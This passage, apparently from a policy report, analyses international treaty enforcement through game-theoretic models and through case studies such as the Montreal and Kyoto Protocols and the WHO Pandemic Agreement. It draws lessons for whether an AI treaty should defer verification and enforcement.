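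With three members, each cuts 2 and has a net gain of 2. A member that left would also gain 2, because the remaining pair would cut 1 each, so no member has a reason to leave. With four members, each cuts 3 and has a net gain of 4.5. A member that left would gain 6, because the other three would cut 2 each, so it would leave. No treaty with more than three members is stable.

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, let countries invest in clean technology too. The treaty limits emissions but cannot specify investment, and its members decide how long it lasts. Their argument has several steps:

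1. Countries invest too little before each new negotiation, since one that already has clean technology will have to accept deeper cuts. This is the hold-up problem again.
2. A full coalition avoids the problem by signing a long treaty.
3. If a country stays out, the others may prefer a short treaty, so that they can bring it in next time.
4. Under a short treaty the members invest less and later emit more, which also harms the country that stayed out.
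5. Expecting this, the country joins.

The threat works without anyone having to carry it out, and the coalition can be large. With a discount factor of 0.9, Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members if the cost of clean technology rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy, and up to four if it rises twice as steeply. If the treaty could specify investment, the limit would go back to three.

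The model supports deferring enforcement much less than it appears to. Its treaty leaves out investment, and it assumes that members obey the emission limits. A drafter who removed inspections would undermine the limits, which must be firm for the argument to work.

It also fits AI badly because a climate treaty needs dozens of countries, whereas a handful lead in AI, and even in the pessimistic model three can cooperate. The threat also depends on when countries invest. Harstad reports that when Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) changed that timing in the model, short treaties no longer caused hold-up and the coalition became small again. AI companies can change their spending plans within a single negotiation, so a threat that depends on slow investment is unreliable here.

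New data centres make a promise not to train large models harder to keep, unlike clean technology, which makes climate promises easier to keep. Harstad calls investments that make a promise harder to keep "brown technology" and finds that a treaty may have to limit them. An AI treaty that did not cover investment would let the temptation to cheat grow.

Harstad also examines less demanding treaties. Suppose members give one another's benefits only half their full weight, so that each cuts half as much for a given membership. The treaty can then hold five members instead of three. Each member cuts 2, as in the three-member treaty, so the total rises from 6 to 10. But if only three countries matter, the modest treaty gains no members, each cuts 1, and the total falls from 6 to 3. Frontier AI is closer to the three-country case. Supporters of a modest treaty should be able to name the states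 it would bring in and explain why they matter.

### Why elected governments may prefer a weak treaty

In the models so far, each country is a single decision-maker. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) adds an election. A government negotiates a treaty with a foreign country, voters keep or replace that government, and the winner chooses to comply or accept a penalty. The green party finds compliance less burdensome than the median voter does, and the brown party finds it more burdensome.

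In an invented example, compliance costs the green party 2, the median voter 4 and the brown party 6. Both parties would comply if the penalty were 7 and neither would if it were 1, so in both cases the treaty gives the voter no reason to prefer one party. If the penalty were between 2 and 6, only the green party would comply, and Battaglini and Harstad call that treaty weak.

A green government would choose a penalty just below 6, because the voter would rather comply, at a cost of 4, than pay almost 6, and only the green party would comply. A brown government would choose a penalty of 2, because the voter would rather pay 2 than comply at a cost of 4, and only the brown party would refuse to comply. Either government improves its chance of re-election by signing a treaty that the country may break. Either would sign one if it valued holding office enough, even where a strong treaty or none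 at all would be better for the countries involved.

When governments can also choose how much to promise, they promise too much. A government that expects its rival to do less than the treaty requires will set a higher target to compensate, which makes the treaty ambitious but unreliable. Battaglini and Harstad's example is the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. American negotiators had planned to hold emissions at 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore took charge and pushed for a 7% cut, which the Senate was unlikely to accept. Gore lost the 2000 presidential election, and the new administration abandoned plans to ratify the treaty. These events fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that Gore cared about the climate and misjudged the politics.

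In this model, weak enforcement makes signing easier, for reasons that have little to do with solving the problem. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the model's assumptions hold. It assumes competitive elections, which China doesn't have, and parties that voters can tell apart on AI. It also assumes that the foreign country will reliably impose the penalty, which is doubtful when the offender is a superpower.

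The timing assumption, that an election falls between signing and compliance, is more useful to drafters. If a duty takes effect within weeks, the government that signs it must also comply with it, and has less to gain from weak enforcement. A two-year delay before enforcement would include at least one US federal election.

The model leaves out the effect of fast investment, which makes compliance more expensive for both parties as companies spend more on training. If their costs rose from 2 and 6 to 4 and 8, the penalty of 7 that once bound both parties would bind only the green party, and the strong treaty would become weak without anyone amending it.

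### Is enforcement necessary?

Some scholars, known as the managerial school, think all of this exaggerates the problem of cheating. The best known are the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. They argue that states mostly keep their treaties, and that when states don't, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or staff, and the time that social and economic change takes. They doubt that governments would put so much effort into negotiating treaties if they didn't expect to be bound by them. They therefore recommend help with compliance, better ways to settle disputes and, above all, openness about what each state is doing. Managerialists also point out that international bodies rarely punish anyone.

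A related group, which Downs calls transformationalists, thinks strong enforcement does harm. They believe states that join a treaty learn from one another and gradually come to want more cooperation, unless threats of punishment scare them off or turn meetings into quarrels. Transformationalists would avoid coercion, admit nearly every state, begin with soft duties and require near-unanimity to change them.

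In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied for the enforcement school that states make agreements only as deep as they think they can enforce. Good compliance may then mean only that the treaties require little. In the repeated game, when the payoff from cheating is 3.1 instead of 5, almost everyone complies without inspections. Governments that apply what they learned from such treaties to a ban on frontier training will underestimate how much enforcement it needs.

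Downs adds that rare punishment is poor evidence against enforcement, because a threat that works is seldom carried out. The managerial causes of noncompliance may also be more deliberate than they look. Negotiators often choose unclear words because they couldn't agree on clear ones. If the ambiguity were an accident, states would be glad to clear it up once a dispute revealed it. A shortage of staff can reflect a government's priorities, and paying a violator to build capacity may lead others to think compliance isn't urgent.

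Downs also doubts the transformationalists' account of why states change their minds. The United States pushed to restrict chemicals that damage the ozone layer partly because its manufacturers had developed substitutes. Satellites made arms control easier by reducing the need for inspectors on the ground. Waiting for reluctant states also has drawbacks. If France and Germany had weakened the first European Community to suit Britain, integration might have gone much more slowly. Downs's data on environmental agreements also support starting with fewer members and stricter rules.

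The enforcement school also has a problem. Fearon argues that if weak enforcement were all that kept states from valuable cooperation, their leaders would be frustrated and looking hard for better monitoring. But many American officials in the 1950s weren't. They expected to win the arms race, or at least to outlast the Soviet Union, and preferred that to any deal on offer. A government that thinks it is winning the AI race may also prefer racing to any available deal, in which case no inspection scheme would persuade it to agree.

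The managerialists are probably right about many of the duties in an AI treaty. A country without trained testers needs help more than threats, and states have little reason to break a rule about which office to call in an emergency. Their argument applies less well to a limit on training frontier models, because a state could gain a great deal by breaking it.

Strict penalties can also deter states from joining an agreement. Downs suggests that trade negotiators long accepted weak penalties because every government expected to want to break the rules in some future recession. The penalties were high enough to discourage frequent violations but low enough that a government could still break the rules when it needed to. That compromise makes more sense for tariffs, where a breach does limited damage, than for a training run that nobody can undo.

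### How a weak text can block a stronger one

A weak treaty may be worse than a slow start if it makes a strong treaty less likely. The simplest way it could do this is by relieving public pressure. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration proposed Open Skies, under which the two superpowers would allow flights over each other's territory. Fearon describes how Secretary of State John Foster Dulles valued the proposal as a way to deflect demands for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race it was winning. After an AI disaster, signing a weak treaty could similarly reduce voters' demands for a strong one, whether or not anyone intended it.

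Opponents of enforcement may also gain a veto. Transformationalists favour near-unanimity because it assures hesitant states that their duties won't grow without their consent. A government that wants no inspections then does better inside the treaty, where it can block them, than outside. Under the old trade rules, a government that lost a dispute could stop the ruling from taking effect. The Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, reversed this, and rulings now stand unless every member rejects them. The change was part of a package that also lowered trade barriers, and Downs concludes that there would have been no agreement without the stronger enforcement. If an AI treaty starts with a veto, removing it would likewise require offering opponents something they want just as much.

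If the duties are vague, a reluctant government can also say that anyone who proposes clearer wording is reopening a settled question.

A weak treaty can also help later negotiations. Fearon points out that an established institution makes failure to agree more politically damaging. When trade rounds stalled, the business press warned that the system might collapse, and no government wanted the blame. Repeated talks also produce precedents that later negotiators can settle on. An annual AI conference might put similar pressure on whoever was holding up the inspection rules, provided the public could see who it was.

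States blocked by a veto can write a stricter treaty among themselves. In 1997 more than a hundred were ready to sign a ban on landmines, although Russia, China and India refused to take part and the United States wanted changes. That ban is useful even if some large armies stay out, because each signatory gives up its own mines. But a strict AI treaty without the United States or China would leave many of the most capable developers unrestricted, so its supporters would still need the consent of the governments that had blocked them.

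## What happened when conventions left compliance rules for later?

Negotiators of environmental treaties have often agreed on a duty and left the compliance procedure for a later meeting, usually through an enabling clause. The table shows how long after each treaty opened for signature the parties adopted the procedure.

| Treaty and clause | Opened for signature | Missing part adopted | Time taken | How the parties could decide | What the missing part does |
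|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone), Article 8: at the first meeting | September 1987 | June 1990 (interim), November 1992 (final) | 2 years 9 months, then 5 years 2 months | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed | Help, cautions, suspension of treaty privileges |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate), Article 18: at the first session | March 1998 | December 2005 | 7 years 9 months | Consensus, with an amendment for binding consequences | Cuts to the next emissions allowance, suspension from emissions trading |
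| Basel Convention (hazardous waste): general power to create committees | March 1989 | December 2002 | 13 years 9 months | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed | Advice, help, a cautionary statement |
| Rotterdam Convention (trade in hazardous chemicals), Article 17: "as soon as practicable" | September 1998 | May 2019 | 20 years 8 months | Consensus, or three quarters for a new annex | Advice, help, a statement of concern |
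| Stockholm Convention (long-lasting pollutants), Article 17: "as soon as practicable" | May 2001 | May 2023 | 22 years | Consensus | Mainly advice and help |
| Cartagena Protocol (modified organisms), Article 34 on compliance: at the first meeting | May 2000 | February 2004 | 3 years 9 months | Consensus | Advice, help, cautions |
| Cartagena Protocol, Article 27 on liability: within four years of the first meeting, if possible | May 2000 | October 2010 | 10 years 5 months | Consensus, then ratification | Makes those responsible for damage respond to it |
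| WHO tobacco convention: no clause requiring a procedure | June 2003 | No compliance committee | Still open | Not applicable | The parties review one another's reports |

Parties adopted a compliance procedure within eight years when the convention set their first meeting as the deadline, but took more than twenty when it said only "as soon as practicable." The deadline probably helped, but there are very few treaties to compare, and they differ in other ways. Under the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, many developing countries would not accept a compliance committee without firmer promises of money and technology. The parties had never agreed to allow votes on such decisions, so a few objectors could block a committee.

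Supporters of the Rotterdam Convention's compliance procedure eventually got past its opponents in 2019 by rewriting it as an annex, which three quarters of the parties can vote to adopt. They won the vote 120 to 6. Parties had a year to opt out, and the annex took effect for the rest in November 2020.

The Cartagena Protocol offers a cleaner comparison because the same governments left both compliance and liability for later in the same text. They set up the compliance committee on schedule, at their first meeting. They adopted the liability rules, which decide who must act when a modified organism does damage, more than two and a half years late. These rules are in a separate treaty, which entered into force only in 2018 and binds only the states that ratify it. Governments apparently settle deferred issues faster when little is at stake. The committee mostly gives advice, whereas liability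 could be expensive for exporters.

The tobacco convention has managed without a compliance committee, perhaps because a government that taxes cigarettes or bans advertising mainly benefits its own citizens and loses little if a neighbour does neither. In 2012 the parties adopted a protocol with detailed duties on smuggling, which does cross borders. The protocol entered into force in 2018.

These gaps are long by the standard of the break-even condition. If insisting on a compliance procedure would have delayed signature by two years, signing first was worthwhile only if the duty without enforcement was worth at least 61% as much as the duty with it for the Montreal Protocol, and at least 90% as much for the Rotterdam Convention.

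### Montreal's early trade limits

The Montreal Protocol controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It came only 30 months after the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework that set no limits. The protocol's original text, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), sets precise limits, but Article 8, on breaches, is one sentence long. Each party had to hold its consumption of the main CFCs to the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years.

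*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) reports that the United States proposed an elaborate procedure near the end of the talks. Some European participants saw it as a tactic to clutter the agenda, and the negotiators had neither the time nor the consensus to work it out. After the protocol was signed, a group of legal experts developed a procedure, which the parties adopted on an interim basis in UNEP's *Decision II/5* (1990). They made it interim because several governments, led by Norway, thought they would need something tougher.

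In 1990 the parties were also creating a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries stop using the chemicals. The United States had asked for detailed enforcement rules before signature three years earlier, but it became less supportive of a strong procedure because it did not want to be found in breach over its contributions to the fund. Some Latin American governments were also suspicious of strict rules. Victor concludes that countries worried about their own compliance weakened the final result.

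The new committee did little during the interim period in 1990 and 1991, so the drafters wrote the final version with no real experience of what worked.

The parties adopted that version in 1992 through UNEP's *Decision IV/5*. Under the procedure, set out in UNEP's *Annex IV*, a committee of ten governments hears complaints by one party against another. The accused government normally has three months to reply. A party that cannot comply despite its best efforts may also report itself. The committee can gather information in a party's territory only at that party's invitation. It seeks an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations, but the meeting of all the parties makes the decisions.

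The original text of the Montreal Protocol already gave parties a way to put pressure on states that had not joined, because Article 4 restricted trade with them. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from those states. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to them, and other parties had to count such exports as part of their own consumption. Parties also had to discourage the export of technology for making or using CFCs.

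A country that had not joined could avoid the import ban by showing with data that it obeyed the limits anyway. By Victor's count, the committee considered data from 22 such countries and accepted it from 13. The rule therefore pressed countries to obey the limits as well as to join, and Victor thinks the threat of the ban helps explain why so many joined.

Even the trade article left some parts for later, with deadlines. The parties had three years to list products that contained the chemicals, and they adopted a list in 1991. They had five years to decide whether it was feasible to restrict goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, and in 1993 they decided it was not.

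Funding put pressure on members, much as trade did on outsiders. Most of the committee's early work concerned governments that had failed to report how much they produced and used. In 1993 it invited nine of them to explain why. Six came, and five governments submitted their figures at the meeting or shortly before it. Mauritania did not report until the committee recommended removing its special status as a developing country, which would have ended its access to the fund. It then sent the data within days. Russia ignored repeated requests even for estimates, and complied fully only when it needed the committee to approve a plan on which its outside funding depended.

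Reporting was worse where no funding was at risk. The fund's condition covered only the initial figures, and in 1995 about half the parties still had not reported their annual data for 1993.

### How much did cheap substitutes matter?

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of an environmental treaty that worked. Within a decade of its signing, production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%. But people disagree about why. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, argued that the agreement set off a vast search for substitutes. Others say that substitutes were already available, or that industry backed the cuts because it had made a breakthrough. If they are right, the treaty mostly required what companies were about to do anyway, and we can learn little from its design.

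Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested this by looking at when scientists and inventors became interested in the substitutes. Dugoua compared 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. The earlier version of the paper found that, after the agreement, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. If the substitutes had been ready in 1987, companies would have had less reason to start inventing them afterwards. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation, and also rejected the view that the treaty merely wrote down what states would have done alone.

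Cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were at least partly a result of the Montreal Protocol. The evidence does not show which part of the treaty was responsible, and alarm about the Antarctic ozone hole was growing in the same years. The compliance procedure can have contributed very little. No version existed until 1990, and the committee received its first formal submissions, from Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine, in 1995. By then most rich countries had passed laws that phased out the main chemicals faster than the protocol required.

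Deferring the compliance rules did little harm under the Montreal Protocol because the parties could measure compliance, the first text already included the trade limits, and companies could sell a replacement to the same customers. Drafters of an AI treaty can copy the first two features. For example, they could restrict chip sales to countries outside the treaty from the day it takes effect. But a company told to stop training larger models has no obvious replacement product to sell, so companies would be much more tempted to cheat than they were with refrigerants.

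Montreal's drafters also made the limits easy to tighten. If consensus failed, two thirds of the parties voting could speed up the cuts for chemicals already listed, provided those parties accounted for at least half of consumption. The new limits bound every party after six months, without fresh ratification. The protocol is close to the hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend for AI.

### Kyoto and the loss of Canada

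The Kyoto Protocol set legally binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Like Article 8 of the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto's Article 18 required the parties to approve a compliance procedure at their first session. But it also required any procedure with binding consequences to be adopted by amending the protocol. An amendment would take effect only after three quarters of the parties had ratified it, and it would bind only those that had, so a country that feared the penalty could decline to ratify.

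Negotiators agreed on a compliance procedure in Marrakesh in 2001, less than four years after they finished the Kyoto Protocol. They could not formally adopt it until the protocol was in force. After the United States refused to ratify, entry into force depended on Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004. A deadline set for the first meeting therefore depends on whether and when enough countries ratify the treaty.

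On paper the procedure was the toughest in the table. An enforcement branch could suspend a country from emissions trading. A country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for every tonne of excess. The parties adopted these rules by ordinary decision. Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment that would have made the consequences binding, but the parties never adopted it.

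Suspension worked reasonably well. In April 2008 the enforcement branch barred Greece from emissions trading because of faults in its system for measuring emissions. Greece regained access that November after fixing them. The deduction was much weaker, because it applied to a future allowance that the offender would help to negotiate. A country that expected a penalty could ask for a looser limit next time or refuse to take one. Japan and Russia declined limits for the second period, though neither did so to escape a deduction.

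Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to bring its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were well above that target. In December 2011 the government announced its withdrawal. Environment Minister Peter Kent said that meeting the target would have meant sending about 14 billion Canadian dollars abroad. The protocol allowed any party to leave with a year's notice, and Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the commitment period ended. The enforcement branch never ruled on whether Canada had exceeded its limit.

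The amendment probably would not have kept Canada in. Canada left lawfully, so a binding penalty would not have constrained it either, and might have made it leave sooner. Drafters could have done more by using the withdrawal clause to keep a departing country responsible for the period already under way. The countries that stayed did meet their limits, some by buying credits from others. Many in eastern Europe had allowances to spare because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, so their record is little evidence of how strong the procedure was.

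### Two ways of adding detail to a framework

The air pollution convention of 1979 started with even less than the Vienna Convention. In *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, Bodansky and Diringer (2010) explain that states had not agreed on how bad acid rain was or whether it needed a strong response. They accepted monitoring and research instead of commitments. The results reduced the uncertainty and helped persuade governments to act.

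The parties then added duties one pollutant at a time. A 1985 protocol required its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not join. Protocols on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds followed in 1988 and 1991. Enforcement rules came later. The 1991 protocol required the parties to develop a non-compliance procedure, and a second sulphur protocol in 1994 set one out, modelled on the Montreal Protocol's. In 1997, 18 years after the convention, the parties created a single committee for all the protocols.

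The 1992 climate convention similarly began with a loosely worded aim that industrialised countries would return their emissions to 1990 levels. Its enabling clause was also weak, requiring the parties only to "consider" a consultative process for questions about implementation. By 1998 they had agreed on most of the text for this process but not on who would sit on its committee, and they never set it up.

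Climate negotiators then moved to binding emissions targets within five years, before the largest emitters had agreed to share the burden. When they tried to extend the approach at Copenhagen in 2009, they produced a political accord that the conference did not formally adopt. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, by contrast, each country sets its own target and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to reach the target. Article 15 provides for a committee that must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The parties had little to fear from it, and they settled its rules in December 2018, 32 months after the agreement opened for signature and slightly faster than anything in the table. The mild design attracted nearly every state, but it did not keep the United States, which left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

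Research helped with acid rain because much of the disagreement came from a lack of knowledge, but better data could not settle how rich and poor countries should share the cost of cutting greenhouse gases. Frontier AI involves both kinds of disagreement. Joint testing could show governments how dangerous a model is, and a framework that began with testing might therefore progress as the acid rain convention did. Testing would do less to persuade a government that is ahead to give up its lead.

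Bodansky and Diringer also describe institutions that became stronger without a clause requiring it. The convention on trade in endangered species originally had no compliance system. Its parties created a standing committee in 1979, which later began recommending trade suspensions against persistent offenders, although the treaty text does not mention this power. The European Court of Human Rights, which states needed time to trust, had issued only nine judgments by 1970 but was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year by 2010. Bodansky and Diringer warn that this growth is not inevitable and that some regimes become weaker. It can also take decades, which is a long time for a treaty about AI.

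### The Pandemic Agreement is still waiting for its annex

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025, after three years of talks. The United States did not take part in the final negotiations, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The hardest question was what countries should get in return for sharing samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. The negotiators deferred most of the answer to an annex.

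Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025) settles some of the terms for sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers give WHO access to a targeted 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments. They donate at least 10% of production and provide the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. An annex still has to define which pathogens count, who must sign contracts and on what terms. All parts of the system must start at the same time, so no country has to share its samples while it waits for the benefits.

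This deferral differs from the others because Article 31 prevents the agreement from opening for signature until the Assembly has adopted the annex. In most of the treaties above, governments signed first, and reluctant ones could then delay the missing part with few consequences for themselves. Here, delaying the annex stops the whole agreement, so supporters of benefit-sharing keep their bargaining power, and everyone who wants the rest of the agreement has a reason to finish the annex.

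The working group was supposed to deliver the annex to the Assembly in May 2026 but did not finish it in time. Its draft of 29 April still contained 450 pairs of brackets in 17 pages, each marking words the negotiators had not agreed on, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026). The Assembly extended the talks to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026).

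The dispute is about control as much as money. The African countries have proposed that pathogen materials and data stay with the countries or regions that supply them. Manufacturers would get access only after accepting the supplier's terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The European Union informally suggested two routes, one open to anyone and one for those who accept binding obligations. Developing countries objected that companies could use the open route to avoid sharing benefits. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that when the ninth round opened in November, the African countries again insisted that access and benefits be on an equal footing.

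Some of this trouble comes from the main agreement. Medicines Law & Policy argues that the annex would probably have been much easier to negotiate if the agreement had contained firmer commitments on intellectual property and technology. Developing countries that did not get those commitments in 2025 are now seeking similar benefits through the annex. Fearon's bargaining model would predict this, since the governments postponed the dispute without settling it.

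After the September round, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that a few delegations saw no reason to rush because the stakes were so high. But in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who co-chaired the original talks and returned in November to help lead the annex talks, calls a long negotiation risky because the people who know the subject move on. Amprou also defends signing something less ambitious than governments first wanted and building on it. The signature rule now prevents governments from doing that without the annex.

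According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the ninth round of talks on the agreement's pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement, and member states repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027. Eighteen months after the Pandemic Agreement was adopted, no state has been able to sign it. If a pandemic began tomorrow, governments would have only the World Health Assembly's request that they follow the agreement voluntarily. The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, is making its own deals with some African countries. Those deals could move pathogen data outside the planned WHO system before that system is set up.

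Governments used a faster method for other parts of pandemic policy. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, an older set of WHO rules whose amendments bind every member state that does not opt out in time. The 2024 amendments took effect in September 2025, without waiting for ratifications.

The Pandemic Agreement enters into force thirty days after its sixtieth ratification. The tobacco convention, which needed forty, entered into force 20 months after it opened for signature. If the annex passes in May 2027 and the sixty ratifications come as quickly, the agreement would enter into force in early 2029. Its conference of the parties must first meet within a year of that date, and is not due to approve a mechanism for reviewing how well countries comply until its second meeting. The agreement already requires this mechanism to be non-punitive, limits it to non-binding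 recommendations and requires its rules to be adopted by consensus.

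## What do studies of many treaties show about enforcement and later deepening?

The best-known treaties may not be typical, so some researchers have scored dozens or hundreds of treaties on the same features and looked for patterns. Downs and his colleagues examined fifty environmental agreements from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five called for something vague, such as "appropriate action". Only ten specified a sanction, a way of imposing one, a fine or enforcement under national law.

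They also scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation. Downs takes this as evidence that governments are reluctant to make demanding promises without enforcement.

However, the depth score measures how much behaviour had changed since signature, according to published accounts, not how much change the text required, so a demanding treaty that everyone ignored would count as shallow. The correlation between enforcement and depth may exist because governments attach enforcement to demanding treaties, or because enforcement makes treaties work. The correlation also depends heavily on the few agreements that had any enforcement, and Downs calls the depth scores crude.

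A better test would compare deep treaties that differ only in their enforcement. Downs points out that too few such treaties exist, because governments usually attach enforcement to deep treaties. Deep treaties with weak enforcement often had trouble. Many governments did not comply with the ambitious but weakly enforced fishing agreements they made under eleven fisheries commissions. Under the old trade rules, which let the losing side veto a ruling, the United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus, and Canada restricted exports of unprocessed salmon and herring.

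### What do states write down?

*What's left out and why?* (Koremenos, 2013) covers a broader sample of 234 agreements, drawn at random from four fields in the UN's treaty collection. A third contain formal punishments. The share is 46% in economics, 44% in human rights, 17% in security and 9% in the environment. Much of the statistical evidence on enforcement comes from environmental agreements, which are the least likely of the four to include formal punishments.

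One team of coders judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve, and a separate team recorded its terms. Agreements were about 29 percentage points more likely to include formal punishment when the parties had strong incentives to cheat. They were 43 points more likely to include it when a government might be unable to keep its promise, for example because its successors would want to break it.

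Monitoring is more common than punishment, especially in disarmament. *Monitoring provisions* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 60% of all agreements in the sample and 89% of the disarmament agreements provide for monitoring. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, reports that an international organisation has a formal role in monitoring 63% of disarmament agreements. Only about a sixth of security agreements contain formal punishments, a puzzle that Koremenos takes up in *Punishment provisions* (2016).

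Disarmament negotiators usually settle how the parties will check on each other, even though formal punishments are rare in security agreements generally. This pattern fits Bernheim and Whinston's argument for leaving the response to a party's discretion. Drafters of an AI treaty have much more precedent for leaving out penalties than for leaving out verification. The disarmament percentages come from a small group, though, since the sample has only 47 security agreements of all kinds.

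States may also understand that someone will punish a breach even if their agreement has no punishment clause. Koremenos's statistical model predicted at least a 50% chance of formal punishments in thirteen agreements that had none. The members of these agreements differed more from one another in political system and military strength than the members of agreements where the model correctly predicted punishment. Koremenos suggests that such different states find it hard to agree on penalties in advance, and that powerful ones prefer to decide case by case.

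One of the thirteen, the 1999 convention against financing terrorism, has no enforcement mechanism, but after the September 2001 attacks the UN Security Council passed a resolution that in effect enforced it. Koremenos found some form of enforcement for five of the thirteen and classed one as a probable failure, which leaves seven unexplained. The comparison of political systems covers only seven of the thirteen, because data were missing for the rest.

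The Security Council would be a poor substitute for penalties written into an AI treaty, since the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Koremenos writes that the Council imposed no sanctions on Syria over a suspected secret nuclear programme because Russia and China supported the Syrian government.

### Does enforcement keep countries out?

Many scholars assume that deeper treaties attract fewer members. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They recorded whether each text had certain features and counted its ratifications up to 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. The table gives their estimates, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

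| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, quantified obligations | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +360% to +1,110% |

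Countries seem to avoid treaties with precise targets, but monitoring and enforcement have no clear effect on whether they join. The estimates are uncertain enough that enforcement could still reduce a treaty's membership by a fifth. Bernauer and colleagues found similar results when they looked separately at rich, poor, large and small countries. That matters for AI, where the participation of a few powerful states is more important than the total number of members.

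If this holds for AI, drafters who give up inspections to attract signatures may be making the wrong concession. A vaguer duty would probably attract more countries than a precise duty without inspectors, though it would be harder to verify. Offering help, such as training for a country's testers, might attract more countries than either. The huge estimate of assistance's effect is probably too high, because negotiators are most likely to include aid in treaties they already want poor countries to join.

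The finding on enforcement has two possible explanations besides the obvious one. Bernauer and colleagues admit that most enforcement clauses in environmental treaties may be too weak to deter anyone. Enforcement may also have two effects that cancel out, because it gives governments that expect to break the rules a reason to stay away, while governments that fear cheating by others may join only if the treaty has it. *(Re)discovering the continent* makes a strong form of the argument about governments that fear cheating, claiming that without the right terms, states will often not ratify at all.

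The study also looks at treaties only after negotiators have finished the text, when much of the resistance to enforcement may already be over. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) discusses agreements in which some states pollute and others suffer the damage. The polluters know that any sanctions will fall on them, so they block the sanctions or refuse to join, and the victims may have to pay them to stop polluting. Negotiators of the treaties in the study may likewise have removed the clauses most likely to deter members. Bernauer and colleagues think they may have underestimated how much enforcement deters countries from joining.

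This limits what the figures can add to the break-even condition. The delay from insisting on enforcement includes the extra time to negotiate the text and any extra time to ratify it. Bernauer and colleagues give some reason to think ratification won't take much longer, but their data don't cover the negotiations, where a dispute over inspections would cause most of the delay.

### Which treaties achieve their aims?

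Attracting members is only useful if the treaty has an effect. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies that measured treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Those studies covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, an interview with one of the researchers. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what they were meant to. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect on average.

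Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice that seemed likely to help in those five fields. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

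Information about a breach can help only if somebody acts on it, so the result on transparency doesn't necessarily count against verification. Under the Montreal Protocol, several governments reported their figures only when money was at stake. The result is also an average across five fields, so it can't show what inspectors in a data centre would achieve. A human rights treaty, for example, may ask governments to report on themselves, and a government that tortures prisoners is unlikely to report it.

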